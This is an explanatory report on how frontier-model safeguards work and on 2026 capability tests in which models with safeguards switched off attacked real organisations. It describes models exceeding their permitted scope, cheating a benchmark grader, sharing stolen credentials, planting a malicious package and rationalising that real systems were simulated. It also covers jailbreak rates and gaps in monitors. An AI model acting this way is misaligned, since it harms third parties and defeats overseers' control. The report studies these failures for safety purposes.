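# Why AI guardrails can fail when frontier models are run without their deployment safeguards

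## The layers of safeguards around a frontier model, and which of them go with it

AI guardrails are the measures that keep an AI model from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, has two kinds: refusals it learned in training, and protections the developer builds around it in the released product. The same model can therefore behave very differently depending on where it is run. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the version with default access completed only 2.4% of tasks asking for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program showing that an attacker could use a security flaw. Yet in OpenAI's laboratory, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and turned them into a working attack, with experts watching but giving no hints.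 It took 29 hours against a build that lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release.

Safeguards differ partly because some users get more access than others. Shortly before the release, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features. Developers and government testers also switch off many protections to find out what a model can do. In 2026, models running this way attacked real organisations, including Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models and datasets) and three organisations that Anthropic's models reached during tests.

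Trained-in safeguards are the refusals and limits a model learns in training. Deployment safeguards are everything the developer places around the model in a released product. An unsafeguarded run is any run in which some or all of the deployment safeguards are absent, so the term means little unless the reader knows which ones are missing.

### Where each layer sits

A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the numbers until the model behaves as the developer wants, which includes declining certain requests. These trained-in safeguards go wherever the file goes, and a developer can't remove them without producing a different set of weights. Users can sometimes get around them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat refusals. OpenAI tested this layer alone by attacking Astra with its production protections removed. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber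 jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though the comparison favors Astra somewhat because OpenAI generated the prompts to beat its older models. OpenAI also trained a second, stricter refusal boundary into Astra and turns it on for accounts it considers risky, so a signal from outside the weights can determine how strictly the model refuses.

The system prompt is text that a product's operator places before the user's words. It is part of the model's input, and the operator can rewrite it or leave it out. The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. It runs on the operator's machines, and a tester can use a different one.

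The harness and system prompt both seem to matter a good deal for safety, though neither looks much like a safety measure. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its assigned task. With the harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the rate could fall to less than one percent of what it was with the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. Elsewhere in the same technical report, it credits a similar drop to the ChatGPT harness, which leaves some doubt about what exactly it tested. OpenAI also changed the harness and prompt together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

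Classifiers are separate models that read requests or outputs and flag or block dangerous ones. Astra's classifiers work in two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry, and passes anything relevant to a slower model, which compares the response with a list of threats and blocks the response if it ranks as high-risk. For some uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which monitor the numerical patterns inside the model as it answers. If the patterns look dangerous, the system withholds the text until another check determines whether it is harmful. Even activation classifiers are trained separately for each model, and a copy of the model's weights would not include them.

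The developer controls the classifiers but can let others switch them off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, can do this as a trusted partner. AISI's *Incident Report*, about a July 2026 test during which agents targeted real people, describes disabling the developers' cyber classifiers as common practice in such evaluations.

A later safeguard reviews tool calls after a model requests an action and before a computer carries it out. In Codex, OpenAI recommends that customers use a mode called auto-review, which passes any action that needs elevated permissions to another model. That model can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. When OpenAI replayed records of the Hugging Face attack, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. However, a live agent might have looked for another route after an action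 was blocked.

Misalignment monitoring overlaps with the classifiers described above, but those look mainly for a user misusing the model, while monitoring looks for the model exceeding what its user asked for. It usually takes the form of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's system for Astra runs alongside the agent without holding up each step, so harm can happen before the system intervenes. OpenAI does not apply it to one of its older programming interfaces, and for some requests on the newer one, the system can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation automatically.

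Account and access rules are the layer furthest from the weights and sit in the developer's customer systems. OpenAI can restrict, suspend or ban an account, and it can also grant wider access. Its Daybreak Blue programme gives vetted security defenders a more permissive version of Astra if they turn on extra account security.

The last layer is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from other systems. It belongs to whoever runs the agent. It limits what an action can reach, whereas a classifier judges whether the action is harmful. The tester decides how strict those limits are. AISI ran its agents on virtual machines, simulated computers isolated from the rest of its network, and deliberately left them connected to the internet. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal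 server.

### What is present in which setting

The table shows which of these layers are present in each place a frontier model runs. It is based on OpenAI's system card and incident report, AISI's report, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A blank cell means that these documents do not establish whether the layer is present.

| Layer | Public product | Restricted cyber access | Internal coding use | Training runs | Capability tests | Downloaded open weights |
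|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in safeguards | Present | | Alignment tests before use | Often absent | Often kept; absent in helpful-only models | |
| System prompt | Present | | | | Short and generic at OpenAI | |
| Harness | Product harness | | Product harness | | Varies | |
| Classifiers | On | On, looser for approved work | | Often off | Off | |
| Review of tool calls | Available in Codex | | | | Absent from OpenAI's July 2026 runs | |
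| Monitoring | On for Astra, with gaps | On | On | Limited before July 2026, now expanding | Limited before July 2026, now expanding | |
| Account and access rules | Present | Vetting and identity checks | Controls on access to weights | Controls on access to weights | Staff and trusted partners | |
| Sandbox | | | Present | Present | Present | |

There is a gap for restricted cyber access because OpenAI's figures cover the model and the system around it together, so they don't separate the effect of looser classifiers from that of the model itself. The column for downloaded weights is empty because OpenAI and Anthropic were writing about models whose weights they keep. The placement of the layers still implies that a person who downloads a model gets the refusals trained into it and has to supply any other safeguards.

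Capability tests leave a sandbox in place, and often the trained-in safeguards too. A lot then depends on how good that training was, which varies between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that used the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure, which a model could attack instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the planted targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging for Astra, but OpenAI designed the test with the earlier incident in mind, and it cautions in the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

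### Three configurations that reports confuse

Press coverage, and sometimes the developers themselves, use phrases like "without safeguards" for set-ups that differ in an important way.

Turning off the classifiers does not change the model's weights, so the model can still refuse requests. In Anthropic's tests, its models ran without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept what Anthropic calls their "model-specific safety training". Such refusals can by themselves distort a measurement of ability. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge in biology, Astra scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success to get an upper bound, the score rose to 90%. Astra's true ability lies somewhere between those scores, but the test cannot narrow the range.

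A reduced-refusal model is one set up to decline fewer dangerous requests during a test. The wording comes from OpenAI's first announcement of the Hugging Face incident, which described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" (OpenAI, 2026). A developer could reduce refusals by rewriting the system prompt, loosening a setting or training the model further, but the announcement does not specify a method beyond the absence of production classifiers. OpenAI's later technical report is hardly more exact, describing GPT-5.6 Sol as running "without classifiers and with reduced safeguards". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the trained-in layer was still active in those runs, which makes it hard to judge why that layer did not hold.

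"Reduced" can also cover a very wide range. Daybreak Blue illustrates the scale, although it is a product setting and not a test configuration. It raises Astra's completion of proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92%, but on a separate test of more advanced cyber requests, Astra still fully completes only 3.5%. The headline benchmark results that OpenAI published for Astra in *Path to Astra* came from this more permissive setting, so they describe what the model can do for a vetted defender, not for a member of the public with a default account.

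A helpful-only model is a version with different weights, made without the usual safety training. The model itself lacks the refusals, so switching the classifiers back on would not restore them. Either version can be run with the classifiers on or off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested both a safety-trained and a helpful-only version of Astra, with OpenAI's classifiers off during its capability tests of each. The helpful-only version does not always score higher. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it did slightly better than the safety-trained version at predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells (0.45 against 0.42) and slightly worse at predicting the effect of changes to a protein (0.35 against 0.40). Leaving out safety training makes little difference on questions that provoke few refusals.

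### What the tests look like

The simplest standard cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. For example, testers might build a website for an imaginary bakery on their own computer and hide the sentence "the sourdough is ready" in a file that visitors cannot open. If the model reports the sentence correctly, that is good evidence that it broke in, and a program can check the answer automatically.

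AISI still gives each of its tasks a scope, meaning the systems and actions the test permits, and rules about what counts as an intended solution. Guessing the sentence, or finding it in the grading software, would not count.

Exploit benchmarks test a narrower skill. The model gets a piece of software and a description of a known flaw in it, and must write a program that exploits the flaw. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face, has 869 challenges in its current version, drawn from ordinary programs, the Linux operating system and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model succeeds only if it uses the intended flaw to take control of the target and retrieve a flag. ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in V8, also gives credit for partial progress. Astra scored 100% on it, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated. In one task, Astra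 failed to exploit the flaw it was given and got in through a different published one that it recalled from memory. OpenAI then built a newer set of tasks from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends.

A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks. The bakery's would include the shop computers, the mail server and the accounts department as well as the website. The model has to get into one machine, use what it finds there to reach the next, and continue until it reaches the flag. AISI uses both kinds of test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks and The Last Ones, a range that imitates a 32-step break-in at a company. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed the whole chain in 2 of 10 attempts. Testers value ranges because they come closest to a real attack, but a more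 realistic range also gives a model fewer visible signs that the company isn't real.

### Absent and ineffective guardrails

A guardrail can fail in two ways, which need different repairs. First, it may be absent. OpenAI left its production classifiers out of its ExploitGym runs to measure its models' full ability. It later checked and found that the classifiers would have flagged the high-risk steps the models took. The remedy is to restore the missing layer or make another layer strong enough to do the same job.

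A guardrail can also be present but have no effect because it depends on a belief or an instruction that is wrong in this setting. A model trained to avoid attacking real companies will hold back only if it believes the company is real. Anthropic's prompt told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected, and the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. More training against attacking real systems might not have helped much, since a model can follow that rule and still attack a real system it believes is simulated. The false belief does not fully explain the models' behaviour, though, because one of the three continued in some runs after recognising that its target was real.

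In AISI's case, the main problem was that the testers gave their agents open internet access without telling them which actions were off limits there. A passage of AISI's report, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), explains that the need for such limits had not been clear beforehand, partly because the models "were not helpful-only variants" and had been trained to follow a written standard of conduct. In other words, the testers expected the models' training to supply limits that the task left out, which is a lot to ask of training in an exercise whose purpose is to break into systems.

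Both faults occurred in Anthropic's run. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. A classifier has an advantage here because it assesses the attack from outside the model, so the model's mistake about where it is running need not affect that assessment.

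## Deciding which safeguards to switch off for a capability test

Developers measure a model's hacking ability largely to decide what protections it needs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a developer sets a level of ability that would call for extra scrutiny or safeguards, tests whether the model has reached it, and adds safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them. The Forum's members are AI developers, and each has published such a framework.

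Testers switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do without them. If classifiers blocked most of a model's attempts, the model would score low, and a developer who took that score as a measure of the model's capability might conclude that it did not need classifiers.

The decision also depends on the most a model might be able to do. OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls on that basis. Understating a model's ability in a test is therefore more dangerous than overstating it. Elicitation is the testers' term for trying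 to get a model to show the most it can do.

Besides removing safeguards, testers may give a model extra resources to elicit its capabilities. OpenAI let some of its agents on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, reason at far greater length than its products allow. AISI gave its agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Both choices make the measurement more realistic, but they also give a model more opportunity to do something the tester did not intend. OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and the longer they reasoned, the more likely they were to take part.

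A developer needs to know both what a model can do and how much of that its safeguards prevent, and it cannot learn the first from a test of the product. Because the public never uses the model without safeguards, the model's full ability can overstate the danger of a release. What a criminal can do with a released model depends on how well the safeguards hold, and they sometimes fail. In OpenAI's tests, some jailbreaks got past the trained refusals of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. A thief who copied the weights would not face classifiers at all. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), lists theft of weights among the usual risks it guards against.

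### What a refusal does to a score

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 hacking tasks, 60 of which it could solve. It refuses 25 of those 60 and solves the other 35, so it scores 35. If the developer had planned to add safeguards at a score of 50, the developer would release this model without them.

The tester can count the refusals but cannot tell which of the refused tasks the model could have solved. Suppose the model also refuses 15 of the 40 tasks that it could not have solved anyway, making 40 refusals in total. Based on the test alone, its true score could be anywhere from 35, if it would have failed every refused task, to 75, if it would have solved them all. The developer's limit of 50 falls inside that range, so the test cannot show which side of the limit the model is on. Counting every refusal as a success, as OpenAI did in its biology test of Astra, is cautious, but it would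 lead the developer to treat a model that could solve 36 tasks like one that could solve 75. The only way to narrow the range is to get the model to attempt the tasks it refused.

OpenAI's figures for Astra suggest how much safeguards can affect the results of a capability test. The model scored 2.4% on proof-of-concept exploits with default access and 92% with the access given to vetted defenders. A tester who had seen only the first figure would have thought it almost useless for this work. The vetted defenders' version still has some safeguards, so the comparison does not show how the model performs without any.

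The difference between Claude Fable 5's and Claude Mythos 5's scores on a capability test would be hard to interpret, even though Anthropic's system card describes the two products as configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. SC Media reports that when Fable 5's safeguards catch a cybersecurity task, they either block it or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model. Some of Fable 5's successes and failures on a hacking test could therefore be Opus 4.8's. Fable 5's score would still be useful for judging what customers can get from the product, but a developer could learn little from it about the underlying model.

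### Why testers can't simply leave the classifiers on

ExploitGym tasks require a model to write working exploits, so much of what OpenAI's production classifiers would have flagged in its runs was the assigned work. OpenAI's claim that these classifiers would have flagged the high-risk steps is therefore weaker support than it seems for keeping classifiers running during tests, an obvious proposal after the attacks of 2026.

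Anthropic published more detail in September 2026, in an assessment of its own incidents. It ran the records of three incidents through the cyber classifiers of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), on the system prompt and instructions, before the model had done anything. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the text describes an offensive hacking exercise, which the classifiers block.

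Anthropic then ran the classifiers on the models' actions without the prompt or the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record, including many from before the model had reached the public internet. Because a single flagged turn is enough to end a session, leaving these classifiers on would have stopped the exercise almost as soon as it began, and the model would have scored close to zero.

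Code that breaks into a test website for an imaginary bakery could also break into a real bakery's website. A classifier built to stop customers from writing such code doesn't need information about who owns the target or whether the owner agreed to the attack, and it usually can't get it.

Developers also deliberately set classifiers to block too much. Anthropic gives its classifiers a "safety margin", so they block some harmless requests and some low-risk ones that could help either attackers or defenders. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This is reasonable for a public product, where a mistaken block usually wastes some of a customer's time. But in a capability test, every mistaken block hides some of the ability the tester is trying to measure.

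The production classifiers probably would have prevented the attacks on real organisations, but only by blocking the test itself. That is reassuring for the public, who use the model with classifiers on, but it doesn't help a tester who needs the exercise to run.

### The configurations a tester can choose from

The most familiar choice is to switch off the classifiers and leave the model unchanged, as Anthropic did in the runs that led to its incidents. The tester then measures the same weights that customers will use, and the model keeps whatever restraint it learned in training. It also keeps its refusals, which become more of a problem for testers as developers get better at training them. Astra's refusals, for example, held up much better against jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. That is good for the released product, but it leaves testers with more refusals to get past when they want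 to measure Astra's full ability.

Some testers therefore reduce the refusals as well, as OpenAI did in the runs that reached Hugging Face. Nobody knows how many refusals remain in this configuration unless the tester counts them, and the count ought to appear beside the score. A model's habits of declining to write exploits and of stopping at the edge of its permitted target may come partly from the same training. If so, a tester who weakens the first could unintentionally weaken the second. OpenAI has not published a comparison that would settle this, and its description of the reduced refusals is too vague for the Hugging Face incident to settle it.

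Using a helpful-only model removes refusals most thoroughly, and such a model is probably the best stand-in for a stolen model whose thief has trained the refusals away. But because its weights differ from those customers will use, a difference in their scores may not come from refusals alone. A helpful-only model also has the least restraint of its own, which matters much more in some tests than in others. The tester has to control who sees its answers to multiple-choice questions about viruses, but depends almost entirely on the sandbox when the model has a command line and a network connection.

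A tester could also leave the classifiers running but turn off blocking. The model would work without interruption, and the log would show which actions the released product would have caught. One set of runs would then give an estimate of what the model can do and another of how much would get past the classifiers. In the invented example, suppose the tester has found a way past the refusals and the model solves all 60 tasks within its reach. If the classifiers flagged 57 of the solutions, about three would have got through. The second estimate is rough, because a user whose request was blocked might try another wording. This setup doesn't prevent any harm, however, and it makes a poor alarm, since a tester who sees flags on 40% of the turns in a permitted exercise is unlikely to notice when one of them matters. OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same when they replayed their records through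 the classifiers, but only after the attacks.

Anthropic has since built a narrower classifier. It looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. It then blocks the action before the computer carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. The model can still attack the bakery freely, because the classifier checks the target of an attack and allows the permitted one. Anthropic reports that these monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, though it does not give a rate. A false alarm would end a run early and lower the score a little, so the tester should report how many runs ended this way. This seems a minor drawback, since the production classifiers would have ended every run.

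The last option is to keep the released product's harness and system prompt but switch off the classifiers. Testers have usually had a reason to use a short, generic prompt instead, since an attacker would write their own prompt and leave out reminders to behave. But OpenAI's findings after the Hugging Face incident suggest that this practice has a serious downside.

### The hundredfold drop

OpenAI tested how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned task. It reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt of a released product.

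That article names ChatGPT as the product. The technical report, published the same day, names ChatGPT at the start of its alignment chapter and Codex later in the chapter, where it calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI may have tested both products, or one of the names may be a mistake. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the result. Codex's system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and a tester could easily copy those sentences. But a harness also determines which tools a model has. If the drop came from a harness that made the attack harder to carry out, copying the sentences would have little effect.

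"Can fall" is also a weaker claim than "falls". It describes what happened in at least one comparison, and OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the number of runs. If, hypothetically, 20% of runs compromised outside systems under the short prompt, a hundredfold drop would bring the rate down to 0.2%. Anthropic points out that testers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times, and a rate of 0.2% would still produce 20 attacks in 10,000 runs. Anthropic's first review of its own tests covered 141,006 runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Those six runs affected three organisations.

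When agents can help each other, making runs go wrong a hundred times less often may not make an incident a hundred times less likely, because once one agent finds a way out, the others can use it. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent found 14 working user credentials and posted them where the others could read them.

OpenAI does not report whether its models solved as many ExploitGym tasks with the production harness as with the short prompt, which is the most important missing figure for testers. If they did, testers would have no reason to keep using the short prompt. If the score dropped sharply with the harness, the harness hides ability much as a refusal does, and testers face a trade-off between measuring ability fully and keeping runs in scope. A simple experiment would settle this by running the same tasks under both set-ups and counting, for each set-up, the tasks solved by the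 intended method and the runs that left the permitted scope.

The condition about the intended method matters because removing safeguards can inflate a score as well as reveal hidden ability. The grader in OpenAI's internal version of ExploitGym checked whether a model had the flag but not whether it had used the intended flaw to get it. A flag obtained by cheating would therefore count towards the score without showing that the model could exploit that flaw. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident already had the right flag through cheating, and they kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would check their method. Breaking into Hugging Face demonstrated plenty of ability, but the benchmark was not designed to measure it. A production harness that discouraged the cheating might lower the score and make it more accurate.

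### What a reviewer of actions would have stopped

OpenAI replayed records of the Hugging Face attack, and its other main claim is that auto-review, the action reviewer in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in them. In the released product, the reviewer can ask the user to confirm an action. A benchmark that runs unattended overnight has no user to ask, so a tester who adopted the reviewer would have to decide how to handle these requests. The safest rule is probably to treat every request as a refusal and stop the run.

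Anthropic went beyond a replay when it tested auto mode, a similar reviewer in its coding product, Claude Code. It calculated how many actions auto mode would have denied in three of its incidents, then restarted the models from points where a denial would have occurred to see what they did next. The table gives the results and, for comparison, the share of turns that the cyber classifiers flagged.

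| Model in the incident | Turns flagged by each cyber classifier | Actions auto mode would have denied | Behaviour after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Over 40% | 66% | Often tried a similar action and met another denial |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Over 40% | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real target and went on gathering information |
| Internal research model | Over 40% | 7% | Only rarely tried to continue the attack |

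Mythos 5's persistence is the clearest evidence that flagging an action is not the same as preventing harm. Anthropic saw the model make only fairly simple changes to get around the denials and expects that auto mode would broadly have stopped it, but says it did not test enough to know how often the model would have succeeded. Claude Code asks the user for approval after three denials in a row, which is part of Anthropic's argument that such an attack could not go far unnoticed. An unattended test would again have no user to respond to that request.

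The 7% for the internal research model is the most troubling figure in the table. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: the attack looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and auto mode's instructions told the reviewer not to block intended activity in such exercises. Testers need this kind of exemption to run the exercise at all. But if Anthropic's explanation is right, the exemption also covered an attack on a real company because the attack used the same techniques as the exercise. A reviewer therefore needs to know which targets the test permits, not only that a test is under way.

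In July 2026, Anthropic claimed that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. The classifier results support this claim only in the sense that the classifiers would have blocked the whole exercise. Auto mode would have caught two of the three incidents. The claim also doesn't cover trusted partners, who receive Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. That model uploaded a malicious software package during Anthropic's test, and the partners' version has no cyber classifiers to stop it. Anthropic also tested the Opus 4.7 incident against the classifiers of other models. Because it has widened the safety margin over time, customers using Opus 4.7 may have had less protection than the table suggests.

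All of this evidence comes from the companies whose models carried out the attacks, and they gathered it afterwards, when they knew exactly what a safeguard would have needed to catch. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a reason to present their products as safer than their experiments. That does not make the findings wrong, and Anthropic published some unflattering ones, including the 7%. But outsiders have had little opportunity to check. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR wants future investigators to have much more access, and The Decoder reports that it asks for the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. For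 the hundredfold drop, that would mean letting an outsider run OpenAI's models under both harnesses and count the results.

### Testing ability and conduct separately

Capability tests are designed to measure what a model can do, but in 2026 several testers accidentally learned from them whether a model would keep to its permitted targets. They could have tested this conduct separately and more safely, because a conduct test does not need a difficult target or a real network.

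In Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, the model gets a capture-the-flag task that it cannot complete honestly. It can reach the flag only by going through a simulated company server and a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic made the exploits easy so that the result would reflect the model's willingness rather than its skill. None of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments where cheating earned rewards did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that the test can at least distinguish a badly behaved model from a better one.

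In a second scenario, Anthropic recreated the conditions of its own incidents and AISI's. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. OpenAI reports that, in its own conduct test, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Sol's rate was 56% on OpenAI's test with planted targets, so the rate seems to depend on the set-up.

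These percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because Anthropic's scenarios use an automated auditor that actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. In every run where a model did serious harm, it had also expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake, which was correct because the situation was simulated. The order of the models is more informative than the rates. AISI's runs used the real internet, with Mythos 5 in 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, and AISI traced 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5. This fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 behaves worse than its other models, although Anthropic designed the scenario after both sets of incidents, so the finding didn't predict them.

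A conduct test is useful to a tester only if it uses the same configuration as the capability test that follows. If a change of harness and prompt can alter a model's behaviour a hundredfold, good conduct in the released product is very weak evidence of how the same model will behave with a short prompt and no classifiers. The conduct test should also come first. Anthropic concedes that before the incidents it had never tested a cyber exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added such a task to its pre-release testing. If AISI had seen a result like Mythos 5's 82% in July, it would have had a strong reason to restrict that model's internet access, or to leave some safeguard in place, before starting the capability test. Testers also have to decide again what to switch off for each new model. AISI acknowledges that it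 had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models grew more capable.

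## Setting the task and its limits for a model that keeps its safety training

After choosing which safeguards to switch off, a tester writes a brief that specifies what the model should attack, what counts as success and what is off limits. In the Anthropic and AISI tests that became known in the summer of 2026, the classifiers were off but the models kept their safety training. A model tested this way has little besides the brief to indicate where it should stop.

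Safety training is harder to apply in a capture-the-flag task than in an ordinary conversation, where a request to break into a website is itself a warning sign and a well-trained model will usually decline. In the task, the tester has ordered the break-in, so the model has to use facts about the target to decide whether to proceed.

The model needs to know two separate things: whether the target is real and whether the test permits attacking it. Security firms attack real companies every day with the owners' consent, while a simulated network can contain machines that the model should leave alone, such as the one that marks the exercise. Suppose the task is to break into an imaginary bakery's website, and a real bakery has the same name. A model that finds the real website might take it for a copy built for the exercise, or it might realise that the bakery is real but assume that the baker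 has agreed to take part. Anthropic's models made both kinds of mistake. Better evidence that the target is real would help only with the first.

### A false statement about the network

The six runs that Anthropic found in its July 2026 review, which make up three incidents, all began with a false statement in the prompt that the model had no internet access. A misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside contractor, Irregular, had left the machines online. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. Each run included about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models had plenty of time to detect that something was wrong.

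Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with nearly the same name. The model noted in its reasoning that the website was real, then downloaded users' data and deleted an account. It attacked this company in four separate runs, and each time it recognised that the system was real and carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

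Claude Mythos 5 was also given a fictional company to break into. It chose a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that the victim will later install, and set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software, but one of them leaked credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's database.

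The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while searching for it. The model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then tried to break into several systems near its old target and succeeded with one. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

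### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay more in the test set-up than in the models' conduct. It had told the models they had no internet access, so they had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

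Some evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models made nearly the same mistake in Irregular's tests. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model attacked the real website even though the prompt ruled out internet access. That models from two companies went wrong in the same way in the same environment suggests the environment was at fault, but the models could also share a weakness that the environment exposed.

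By the end of August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues. In September, it withdrew its July interpretation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said. It now blames "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", in which it continues a task even though this could cause harm.

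If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting the belief should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from the point in the incident record just before it committed to the malicious package, editing the text in front of it and counting how often it behaved differently. With stronger signs of a real network, Mythos 5 said that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way.

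Anthropic then added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet. After that, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. So the model held back when it knew a system was real, but not when it only had good reason to suspect it. In one replay, Anthropic asked how likely it was that the target was real, and Mythos 5 said 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2%. A human tester who saw a 5% chance of breaking into the wrong company would probably check with someone before continuing.

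There is also some doubt about whether the belief was an honest mistake. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident.

This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5, because the copies had not read a brief that ruled out internet access. A model that trusts its brief should need more evidence, but not hundreds of pieces of it. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the brief is right, and each sign it sees is four times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. One sign raises the chance that the network is real from 1% to about 4%. Four independent signs raise it to 72%, and six to 98%.

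The research model avoided this conclusion by supposing that somebody had built a replica of the entire internet. A perfect replica would look identical to the real internet, so no observation could count against this idea. The model should have estimated how likely it was that anyone had built one just for a test.

Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even though signs of a real network kept arriving. Anthropic paused the record at different points and asked the model about this possibility. Up to 88% of answers acknowledged it around the time the model committed to its plan, but by about action 250 only around 15% did. Answers were also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic described them as private notes (27% against 13%). Tools that translate patterns inside the model into words gave some further hints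 of unspoken doubts, but Anthropic treats these as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

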